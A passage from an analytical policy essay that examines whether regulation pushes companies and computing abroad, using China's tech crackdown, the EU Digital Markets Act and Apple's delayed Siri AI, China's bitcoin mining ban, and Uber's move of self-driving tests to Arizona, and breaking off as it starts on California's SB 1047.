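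Tension with the United States is another possible explanation for the fall in investment, since consumer internet companies relied heavily on American investors and stock exchanges. That worry grew sharply after the action against DiDi in July 2021. When Rong and colleagues used only the six months on either side of the guidelines, a period ending that July, the fall was larger, at about 28% instead of 23%. (The draft reports differences in logarithms, converted here to percentages.) When they left out six education industries to exclude the effect of the tutoring ban, the fall was 22%.

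The size of the effect depends more on how one counts. Counting funding rounds instead of participating investors gives a fall of about 17%, and a statistical model that gives more weight to industries with many deals gives a fall of about 34%. All the versions show a fall, but such choices deserve scrutiny because three of the four economists had recently done consulting or sponsored research for platform companies, including Tencent, Ant and Meta.

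The economists write in their summary that the decline "does not appear to be driven by investors simply relocating capital abroad". The draft's data cover only mainland China, so they cannot show what investors did elsewhere. But the growth in other Chinese industries is more consistent with capital moving within the country than leaving it.

### Did the crackdown hold back Chinese AI?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the campaign helped the state steer investment. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview with the Australian policy site The Strategist, she said that private and state-backed investors had increasingly turned to "hard tech" (fields such as chips and robotics, as opposed to shopping apps). On this account, the crackdown could have helped Chinese AI by making its main rivals for capital less attractive.

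The draft by Rong and colleagues allows a rough check on whether investment rushed into state-favoured industries. Its main analysis leaves out 16 industries favoured under the government's "Made in China 2025" plan, which covers new information technology, robots and electric vehicles. If money had rushed into them, adding them to the comparison group would have widened the gap in deal numbers between that group and the platform industries. Instead, the gap narrowed slightly, from about 23% to 21%. There is therefore no sign in the number of deals of a special rush into state-favoured industries in the first year, though the money could have come later or in larger amounts per deal.

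There is also little sign that the crackdown did lasting harm. Alibaba, which paid the largest antitrust fine, made 11 of China's 30 notable AI models in 2025. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention that year, grew out of a hedge fund and did not need venture capital. China might have had more AI start-ups without the crackdown, and its private AI investment is still much smaller than America's. But from October 2022 American export controls also limited the chips its developers could buy, so the effect of the earlier antitrust campaign is very hard to isolate. Most likely the crackdown left China with fewer consumer internet start-ups and had only a small effect on frontier development, though nobody can yet establish whether it sped that development up or slowed it down.

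### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to stop the largest platforms from using their position to shut out competitors. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that run services other businesses need to reach customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, named the first six in 2023: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. They have had to comply since March 2024. Apple, for example, must let competitors' apps and devices use the same iPhone functions as its own products. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide sales. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from directing users to cheaper offers, according to Digital Watch's *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report*.

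The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates access to the European market, wherever a company is based, so Apple could not avoid it by moving staff or headquarters. Apple can avoid having to share a function with competitors by withholding it from Europe, because the duty arises only once Apple offers the function there.

Apple has used this option repeatedly. In June 2024 it told The Verge that "regulatory uncertainties" would keep three features from EU users that year, including Apple Intelligence, its first set of generative AI tools. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025. That September, Apple (2025) listed more delays, including live translation through AirPods, and said it needed time to make features work on other companies' products without exposing private conversations. It also asked the EU to repeal the law. According to Fortune (2025), a Commission spokesman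 replied that there was "absolutely no intention" of doing so.

The largest dispute concerns Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant that can act across a user's apps. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple said the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give any rival assistant access to messages, files and purchases without adequate safeguards, and pointed out that attackers can hijack AI assistants to steal data. It had proposed letting rivals use the same functions through an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, and wanted to launch Siri AI while rolling that program out over 18 months.

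The Commission described the same proposal as a request for an 18-month exemption. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's only" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He argued that an exemption would have denied every other AI assistant an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks as Siri AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a constructive call at the end of June between Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. By early October the talks had stalled and the feature was still missing, according to *Apple-KI* (2026) in the Austrian newspaper Heute.

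The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the DMA allows Siri AI on a condition that Apple refuses to meet. Siri AI's availability on Macs in Europe supports the view that the law matters, since the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA but not the Mac's. A general worry about European privacy law would have kept Siri AI off Macs as well. The security risk is real, but Apple would also gain from an 18-month head start over competing assistants, and it has reason to make delays conspicuous because it is campaigning for the law's repeal.

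Evidence about other companies is weaker. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* states that Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure how to comply with the DMA, but quotes nobody from Microsoft and gives no date. ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, estimates that Google's AI summaries of search results arrived in the EU nine months late and blames the DMA. Data protection law may also have contributed to such delays.

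ITIF also argues that compliance takes engineers away from AI, and reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours on the DMA, a year's work for 355 people. Meta had roughly 70,000 employees at the time, so this was about half a percent of its staff. That is a lot of work, but too little to slow Meta's AI research much.

### Start-ups under the DMA

The DMA could also affect companies it does not regulate. Yang's *Unintended effects of Digital Market Act on new entry and investment* compares DMA-related industries with others in all 27 EU countries from 2020 to 2024, and finds less investment and fewer new firms in the DMA-related ones. The South Korean software policy institute SPRi (2025) reports the same pattern for search, social media and cloud computing.

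These results are far less certain than those for China. Yang's data set has only 1,034 records, about eight per country per year, and covers at most ten months after the gatekeepers had to comply. Investors may have reacted earlier, when the EU adopted the law, but investors worldwide were also turning to generative AI in those years. A comparison within the EU cannot show whether a fall in, say, social media start-ups was specific to Europe.

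*Study Finds Europe’s Digital Regulation Targeting the U.S. Didn’t Help Europe Gain* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, describes a study of 2,276 European venture-backed companies that were sold, listed or closed between 2015 and 2024. It concludes that the DMA did not spur the creation or growth of start-ups. But the law did not apply for most of that period, and the finding does not show that it drove start-ups away.

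Some start-up groups support the DMA. Y Combinator, the American investor in early-stage companies, urged the White House to back it, as TechCrunch's *Y Combinator urges the White House to support Europe’s Digital Markets Act* reported. Allied For Startups' *Position on the first review of the Digital Markets Act* calls for fast enforcement. Their members want access to the gatekeepers' customers, so these groups are not neutral either, but they would be unlikely to support a law that was plainly pushing start-ups out of Europe.

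In its first review of the DMA, in April 2026, the Commission found the law "fit for purpose". The Commission will pursue compliance where gatekeepers build AI into services the DMA already covers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*. Disputes like the one over Siri AI are therefore likely to recur.

### A ruling that attracted investment

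Law can also attract investment. Cablevision, a cable company in New York, wanted to let customers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. Film studios and television channels sued it for copyright infringement, and in August 2008 a federal appeals court ruled for Cablevision. Cloud computing firms had a strong interest in the case because they also store copies that customers make and could have faced the same claims. Courts in France and Germany took the opposite view of similar services.

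*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) compares venture investment in cloud computing firms before and after these rulings. Investment in American firms rose relative to investment in European ones, and the researchers judged the effect both economically and statistically significant. Lehman Brothers collapsed a month after the Cablevision ruling, which makes any comparison between the two continents risky. The paper therefore also compares European countries with each other, and American regions under different appeals courts. The regional comparison helps because the ruling bound courts in only a few states, while the financial crisis hit the whole country.

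The technology industry had an interest in the result. CCIA, whose members included Google and Microsoft, funded Lerner's earlier study of the ruling, according to Intellectual Property Watch.

Supporters of the research often present it as evidence for the value of legal certainty, meaning that firms can tell in advance what the law allows. Certainty is separate from strictness, and a vague rule can cost a firm more than a strict one. Suppose a start-up needs $20 million to build a service. A clear, strict rule adds $1 million in compliance costs. A vague rule adds nothing at first, but leaves a one-in-ten chance that a court will close the service after the company has spent the $20 million. The expected loss is $2 million, twice the cost of the strict rule. Investors can avoid that loss by waiting for someone else's lawsuit to settle the question, and if many of them waited, it would look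 like a collapse in funding.

The Cablevision ruling made the law both clearer and more lenient, so the rise in American investment does not show which change mattered. The European rulings also clarified the law, but they were unfavourable to companies, and Intellectual Property Watch's *Study Finds EU Copyright Law Harms Investment In Cloud Computing* (2012) reported that Lerner found they harmed investment. If certainty alone attracted capital, these rulings should have attracted some too, unless they created more uncertainty than they resolved.

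Clearer rules can bring back investors deterred by uncertainty, but not a company that objects to the rules themselves, and the platform cases include both problems. Rong and colleagues attribute the fall in Chinese start-up funding largely to doubt about what regulators would permit next. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (2025) found that share prices reacted more strongly to Chinese antitrust legislation than to European or American legislation. This suggests that investors expected Chinese officials to use wider discretion, although Chinese platforms also earn most of their money at home and so had more to lose from a domestic law. Apple blamed uncertainty in 2024, but by 2026 the European Commission had rejected its proposals and Apple still withheld Siri AI.

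### What moved

In China, venture investment shifted between industries, and most of the measurable change was domestic. A few Chinese AI companies have since moved to Singapore, but for reasons that go well beyond antitrust.

The Cablevision research measured a change in the gap between American and European investment, without following individual investors across the Atlantic.

The clearest change under the DMA is that products arrived late or not at all. Europe lost no frontier training when Apple withheld Siri AI, which runs on technology from Google. But the decision affects some development work, because Apple also bars developers in the EU from testing or using the new Siri features in their iPhone apps. A European app company that needs those features now has a reason to put a few engineers in London or Zurich.

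## China's ban on bitcoin mining

Chinese platforms could not escape regulation by moving because their customers were in China. Bitcoin miners did not depend on customers in China, and when the government banned mining in 2021, many of them sent their machines abroad within months. The ban is the clearest case so far of a rule driving large-scale computing out of a country.

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs on a shared ledger instead of a central bank. Mining means adding new blocks of transactions to that ledger. Computers compete to guess a number, and about every ten minutes one succeeds and earns new bitcoins plus transaction fees. In May 2021, about 2.9 million specialised machines were competing and drew about 13 gigawatts of electricity, according to *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022).

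A miner needs machines, power and an internet connection, and earns the same reward anywhere in the world. Chinese miners were already used to moving. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) describes how they left coal-powered Xinjiang for Sichuan each rainy season, when hydropower there was cheap. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%.

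The total reward also stays the same when miners quit. If 45% of the machines stop, the other 55% share the same number of bitcoins and earn about 82% more each, if the price holds. Higher earnings attract new machines until the number of machines recovers. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) therefore predicts that a national ban will relocate mining without reducing it for long, which would mean leakage close to 100%.

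### The ban and the move

In March 2021, Inner Mongolia became the first Chinese province to ban mining on environmental grounds. The national government announced its crackdown in May, and Sichuan, Xinjiang and other provinces issued their own bans in May and June. The national ban took effect in September, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023). The official aim was to burn less coal, but Estecahandy notes that the government was also tightening its control over electronic payments.

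The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, has published the most widely used estimates of where mining took place. They give each country's share of the hashrate, the number of guesses that all the machines on the network make per second.

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
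| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share fell from 44% in May 2021 to zero by July, according to AzVision's *US leads world in bitcoin mining after China crackdown sends industry overseas* (2021), which used the same data. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) gives 34.25% for June, although its month labels appear to be one month early.

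Mining began moving away from China well before the ban. Some of the earlier decline in China's share may be an artefact, because an American company, Foundry, started supplying data in February 2021. But the American share had already reached 10.6% that January, so part of the shift was real, and the ban sped it up.

American mining capacity also grew in absolute terms, so the country's larger share wasn't only a result of the network shrinking. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts American capacity at 26 quintillion guesses per second in June 2021 and 71 quintillion in January 2022. The figures don't show how much of that increase came from Chinese machines and how much from new ones.

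Estecahandy, who did three months of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, describes trucks full of machines crossing the border from China. Many owners did not need to follow them, because Kazakh companies rented out space and power. A sales manager at one company, which had just built a 180-megawatt site, received dozens of calls a day from China.

Kazakhstan welcomed miners at first but soon restricted them. Its electricity use rose 8% in 2021, compared with 1–2% in a normal year, and in January 2022 a blackout hit the south of the country along with Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. The government told most miners to stop, and in March it announced the closure of 106 sites. A law regulating the industry followed in April 2023.

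The United States still has the largest share of bitcoin mining, but estimates of that share vary widely. *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems* (Gill, Stinner and Tyrell, 2026) identified 112 operating American sites and calculated that they provided about 69% of the world's hashrate in early 2025. This assumes that every site used efficient, recent machines. With the average efficiency that the Cambridge centre estimated for June 2024, the share would be about 37%. The true share is probably between the two, since miners keep replacing old machines.

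### How researchers locate miners

Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its computing power and shares the rewards. The pool's operator can see each miner's IP address, which usually reveals the country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collects country totals from up to four pools, which together cover 32% to 38% of the network, and assumes that the rest is divided among countries in the same proportions.

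Miners can hide their location by connecting through a server in another country. This slows the connection and can reduce their rewards, so they normally have a reason to avoid it, but a ban makes hiding worth the loss. Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 9% of the world's mining in August 2021, yet the centre knows of no large mining sites in either country.

Hidden mining also explains why China's share seemed to jump from zero in August to 22.3% in September. Nobody could have built that many secret sites in a month. The centre thinks many miners kept mining in China through foreign servers, then became confident enough to use Chinese ones. The totals fit this explanation. Reported capacity in China rose by 30 quintillion guesses per second in September while the world total rose by only about 16 quintillion, so reported capacity outside China must have fallen by about 14 quintillion,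 much of which had probably been in China all along.

Still, most Chinese miners did switch off for a time. Researchers can estimate the total hashrate from how quickly the network adds blocks, so miners cannot disguise it by rerouting their connections. De Vries and colleagues report that by early July the hashrate was 45% below its May level, a drop almost exactly equal to China's earlier share in the pool data. By late December it had nearly recovered, and in February 2022 it set a new record.

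A rough calculation suggests that less than half of China's mining capacity left for good, even under an outright ban. China's 44% share in May 2021 amounted to about 70 quintillion guesses per second, and its 21.1% share in January 2022 to about 40 quintillion. The January figure could be too high, because several of the pools were originally Chinese and may attract more Chinese miners than others do, or too low, because some miners were probably still using foreign servers to hide their location.

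### Carbon emissions

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so moving a mine helps the climate only if the new electricity is cleaner. De Vries and colleagues combined the Cambridge data on miners' locations with data on each country's electricity. They estimated that renewables supplied 41.6% of bitcoin's power on average in 2020 but only 25.1% in August 2021. Carbon emitted per unit of electricity rose by 17%. Miners had lost the hydropower of Sichuan and Yunnan, and many now relied on American gas or on Kazakh coal plants, which are dirtier than China's.

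August 2021 is a poor month to base this result on. The Cambridge data show no mining in China that month, although a good deal probably continued there, and nobody knows how those hidden miners got their power. De Vries and colleagues tested a smaller version of this problem by reassigning the doubtful German and Irish shares to other countries, which raised the estimated carbon intensity by another 3%. August also falls in Sichuan's rainy season, when Chinese mining used to be at its cleanest, so a comparison with August 2020 would probably show a larger increase in carbon intensity than a comparison with the 2020 average.

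Predictions made before the ban were less pessimistic. According to Ibañez and colleagues, a study by Sang and colleagues forecast a change in global emissions of between −0.2% and +4.4%, depending on where the miners went. Using a newer map of mining, Ibañez and colleagues estimate that removing the remaining mining from China would now cut emissions by 2.1 million tonnes a year, while a ban in Canada, which has a cleaner grid, would add 2.5 million. Their model assumes that all the banned mining moves to other countries in proportion to their current shares of mining, so it is not evidence that mining does move.

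The increase that de Vries and colleagues found seems not to have lasted. For its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 49 mining companies with 48% of the world's hashrate. It estimated the companies' electricity sources in two ways, from the grids where the machines were and from what the companies reported.

| | 2020 average | August 2021 | June 2024, from location | June 2024, from company reports |
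|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable share | 41.6% | 25.1% | 32.1% | 42.6% |
| Carbon per kilowatt-hour | 478 g | 558 g | 339 g | 288 g |

The location estimate for 2024 is the fairer comparison with the earlier columns, because de Vries and colleagues also worked from location. By that measure, renewables had regained less than half the ground they lost, but carbon per unit of electricity was well below its 2020 level because gas and nuclear power had replaced much of the coal. (Reports that "sustainable" energy now supplies 52.4% of bitcoin's power count nuclear as well as renewables.)

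The survey probably makes mining look cleaner than it is. American companies were more willing to answer than others, Russia was underrepresented, and no respondent reported any mining in China. Even if the improvement is real, the ban did not cause all of it, since miners were already moving to the United States before 2021. Emissions per unit of electricity most likely rose in the first months after the ban and later fell below their level before it.

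The local harms of mining moved with the machines. Miners leaving China took part of the electricity demand with them, and Kazakhstan had shortages. In Texas, which now hosts about half of American mining capacity, Gill and colleagues found that miners raised nighttime wholesale electricity prices by 19.9% in the counties where they settled.

### What AI training has in common with mining

Like bitcoin mining, frontier training does not need to be near customers. A country that bans mining cannot easily keep out coins mined elsewhere, because bitcoins are interchangeable and buyers rarely care where they came from. But AI developers usually want to sell their models, which gives governments leverage that they lack over miners. A market-access rule can cover an AI model wherever its developer trained it.

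Bitcoin mining machines are only partly like AI chips. A dealer in Kazakhstan's capital told Estecahandy that he had obtained "a huge amount" of mining machines after the ban and that they sold quickly. AI chips also have buyers abroad, as the smuggling of chips into China shows. However, a bitcoin machine can only mine, so its Chinese owner had to ship it, sell it or hide it. If a country restricted frontier training, owners of AI chips there could rent them to other users, who already account for most of the world's AI compute.

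AI chips also need much more expensive facilities. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that mining requires up to $1.2 million of investment per megawatt, while a business that rents out AI computing requires about $40 million. Mining machines work independently and can run in a shipping container, whereas chips in an AI data centre have to exchange data at high speed and need advanced cooling and backup systems. A miner can therefore settle almost anywhere with cheap power, and Gill and colleagues found that industrial electricity prices were the only significant predictor of which American states miners chose. For AI data centres, how soon a site can open matters more than the price of its electricity.

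Mining takes few workers, whereas frontier developers depend on large research teams. Those teams can use chips abroad, so they make it harder for a developer to move only if the law applies to where its people work as well as where its chips are. No export controls kept mining machines in China, while American controls limit where AI chips can go. AI also has nothing quite like bitcoin's fixed reward. If a law stops one developer, its rivals may win some of its customers, but they have to compete for them.

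The largest difference between China's mining ban and most AI laws is that the ban reduced legal income from mining there to zero, while most AI laws leave the business legal and make it somewhat more expensive. After the ban, moving paid for any miner who could earn more abroad than the move cost. Suppose a computing site earns $100 million a year at home and would earn $90 million abroad, after the cost of moving. If the government bans its work, the owner gains $90 million by leaving. If the government instead requires safety tests that cost $2 million, the owner still earns $98 million at home and would lose $8 million by leaving. The Chinese case is therefore a reasonable guide to what a ban on large training runs might do, but a poor guide to the effects of testing or reporting requirements.

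## Uber's self-driving tests in California and Arizona

China's bitcoin miners had to move or shut down, but Uber faced a much milder rule. In December 2016, California told Uber to get a permit for its self-driving test cars, and the company sent them to Arizona instead. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian there. The details only partly support the view that Uber escaped a safety rule and then caused the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

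### The permit and Uber's refusal

A 2012 law required California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write safety rules for self-driving cars, and the DMV's first testing rules took effect in September 2014. They required a trained driver behind the wheel and, as Autoblog (2014) reported, $5 million of insurance. A one-year permit for 10 cars and 20 drivers cost $150. Companies also had to report collisions and each time the self-driving system had to be switched off for safety.

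On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. California's DMV ordered it to stop the same day, in a letter that Quartz reprinted in *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016). Twenty companies already had permits, covering 130 cars and more than 480 drivers.

Uber argued that the rules did not cover its cars. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one able to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work, pointed out in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that Uber's cars needed constant monitoring. He said they were legally no different from a Tesla on Autopilot, which needed no permit. He called this a matter of principle and denied exploiting a loophole. The wording gave him some support, but most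 experimental cars need someone watching them, so his reading would have exempted many of the tests the rules were written for.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* reports that Uber objected to having to report crashes and drivers' interventions, because those reports become public. Neither the fee nor the wait can explain the refusal. According to the same article, the DMV's director offered a review that could take as little as three days. A rule that is cheap and quick to obey can still drive a company away if it exposes something the company wants to keep private, or if the company fears setting a precedent.

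Moving was also easy. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and the next day Uber shipped its fleet to Arizona. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, said, "California may not want you, but we do" (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*). The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that the state required "no special permits or licensing" (*Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016). Arizona did have an oversight committee for self-driving vehicles, whose job included promoting public safety and creating "the most supportive environment possible" for the companies.

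### How much moved

Uber returned to California less than three months after leaving. In March 2017 it accepted a state permit for two cars and 48 backup drivers (Los Angeles Times, 2017). Over the following year it tested about 20 cars in the state, according to Automotive Fleet.

The Arizona operation grew larger. By March 2018, Uber had 40 test cars, 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The self-driving division kept its headquarters in Pittsburgh and employed more than 1,000 people across five locations, including San Francisco.

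Uber moved test cars to Arizona, and jobs for the people who sat in them followed. It did not move its headquarters, and nothing suggests that it moved its engineers. Arizona also offered good weather, so Uber might have done some of the testing there anyway. The 40 cars are therefore not a measure of leakage from California's rule.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber Volvo was approaching at about 45 miles per hour, controlled by Uber's software, with one operator in the driver's seat. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, according to the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data.

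| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her, and the software changes the label to "other" and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software labels her a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
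| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software labels her a bicycle in the car's path and recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software failed partly because it discarded an object's earlier positions every time it changed that object's label, so it could not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

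Once the software detected the emergency, it waited one second before it could brake. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the car did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, a car using the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

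Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid her.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 people breaking its phone rules in less than a year through the few checks it made. The NTSB also listed insufficient oversight by Arizona's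 transport department and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

### Would California's rules have prevented it?

California's permit requirement probably would not have prevented the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, because California had already allowed the same system on its roads. When she died, Uber held a California permit and was testing in San Francisco. The NTSB notes that the rest of Uber's Volvo fleet ran the same software as the car in Tempe, and it describes the switch to one operator per car as a change in the general procedures of Uber's self-driving division.

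California's requirements would have changed little in Tempe. The state required special training for operators, and Uber's operator had completed a three-week course. It also required the operator to control the car or actively monitor it, but Uber's policy already banned phone use, and Arizona law prohibited watching video while driving. No one was checking whether she obeyed. California's conditions, as the NTSB summarises them, did not require a second operator, a review of camera footage or working emergency brakes.

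Public reporting might have helped indirectly, by making Uber more careful or alerting the DMV to a weak system, but the crash reports would have given little warning. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Reports of drivers' interventions would have been more relevant, but companies file them only once a year and can distort them. The NTSB cites criticism that a developer could improve its figures by letting the software stay in control in riskier situations.

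The NTSB's finding against Arizona is compatible with this. The board recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review the plan before the state allows any testing. Such a review could well have exposed Uber's weaknesses. But this requirement would have gone further than the conditions the NTSB lists for California. The board also warned that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules made testing safer, and that California's and Pennsylvania's policies might not be the best approach.

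Pennsylvania's later guidance more directly addressed what went wrong. Since July 2018, the state has asked companies testing above 25 miles per hour to use a second operator or give a lone operator enhanced training. But state officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. Before the crash, Uber was testing in Pittsburgh with no state guidance.

The NTSB also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, for only inviting developers to submit safety assessments and for not evaluating the ones it received. Sixteen developers had submitted one by November 2019, while 62 had obtained testing permits in California. The NTSB asked the agency to make the assessments compulsory and to review them. A national requirement would also have left Uber with less to gain by moving its tests from California to Arizona.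 In 2021 the agency ordered companies nationwide to report crashes involving automated driving, which was part of what Uber had objected to in California.

### Where companies went afterwards

Other developers did not follow Uber out of California. The number of companies with permission to test there rose from 20 in December 2016 to 23 by March 2017, according to the California DMV (2017), and to 62 by January 2019. Permit counts do not measure how much each company drove, and some holders may have tested mainly elsewhere, but a threefold increase makes it unlikely that the rule was driving the industry away.

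The rules affected where companies first ran cars without a driver. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, opened a driverless ride service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. California did not let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. The Phoenix area's wide, dry streets are also easier to drive on than San Francisco's, so regulation was not the only reason Waymo started there. Waymo kept its headquarters in California, and San Francisco became one of its main markets.

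California also suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, owned by General Motors, in October 2023. Earlier that month, one of Cruise's driverless cars had hit a pedestrian after another car knocked her into its path, and had then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV said one reason for the suspension was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could have kept its driverless cars running in Arizona and Texas, but it paused them across the country. When it resumed testing with human drivers in 2024, it started in Phoenix. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of that year.

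By early 2026 Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, under very different rules. California requires separate DMV permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public operation, and its utilities commission must approve paid passenger services. Arizona's 2018 order asked companies running cars with nobody inside to state in writing that they met certain conditions, but the state had no process for checking these statements. Texas, a popular state for expansion, became stricter in 2025 when it passed a law requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. California is still revising its rules, and a draft from the California DMV (2026) rewrites the definition of an autonomous test vehicle, the issue Uber raised in 2016.

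More recently, Tesla launched its robotaxi service where the rules were lighter. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In the San Francisco area, Tesla kept a person behind the wheel because it had no California permit for driverless operation.

Self-driving taxi companies can avoid California's testing rules by testing in Arizona, but they keep returning to California because they can't sell rides in San Francisco without driving there. Once the product is ready, a rule on cars driven in California therefore also controls access to the California market. By contrast, AI companies that threaten to leave California can train a model in another state and still sell it in California.

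### What one death can show

Even if Arizona's roads had been no more dangerous for testing than California's, a fatal Uber crash was more likely to happen in Arizona, because Uber had more cars there. With 40 cars in Tempe and about 20 in California, and the same risk per car, a single death in one of the two states would fall in Arizona two times out of three. If Arizona's lighter rules had doubled the risk per car, the figure would be four times out of five. The location of the crash is thus only 1.2 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, which is very weak evidence that the lighter rules made testing more dangerous. (This assumes that each car drove about as much in both states.)

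The investigation is more informative than the location because it shows how the failure happened. Uber used the same software and the same weak supervision in every city where it tested, and Arizona did not require an official to examine either before the crash. Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after Herzberg's death. California's permit process gave the DMV an earlier chance to ask questions, but the DMV still approved Uber's testing. The process also let California set a condition for Uber's return after the crash. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Uber would have to address the investigations before it could get a new permit.

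If lax jurisdictions mainly attract the developers least willing to accept supervision, the average risk there could be higher even when the local rules make no company behave worse. Uber fits that pattern, since it refused a permit that 20 others had accepted and turned out to have poor safety management. Waymo does not, because it expanded in Arizona while also meeting California's requirements. Determining whether Uber was typical would require crash rates per mile for many companies and evidence of how each behaved before and after it changed states.

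## State AI laws in California and Colorado

An AI developer can leave California and keep its customers there, but a robotaxi company can't. This made it more plausible for opponents of the state's 2024 frontier AI safety bill to warn that companies would leave. The governor vetoed the bill and signed a much milder law a year later. Colorado passed a different kind of AI law in 2024, and the state's largest listed company has since moved its headquarters to Florida.

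### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047. It defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No model on the market in August 2024 was publicly known to have crossed the main threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

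Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before using the model for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned both release and internal use if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026 and would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

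The attorney general could have sought a penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop the violation.

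### The warning and Wiener's reply

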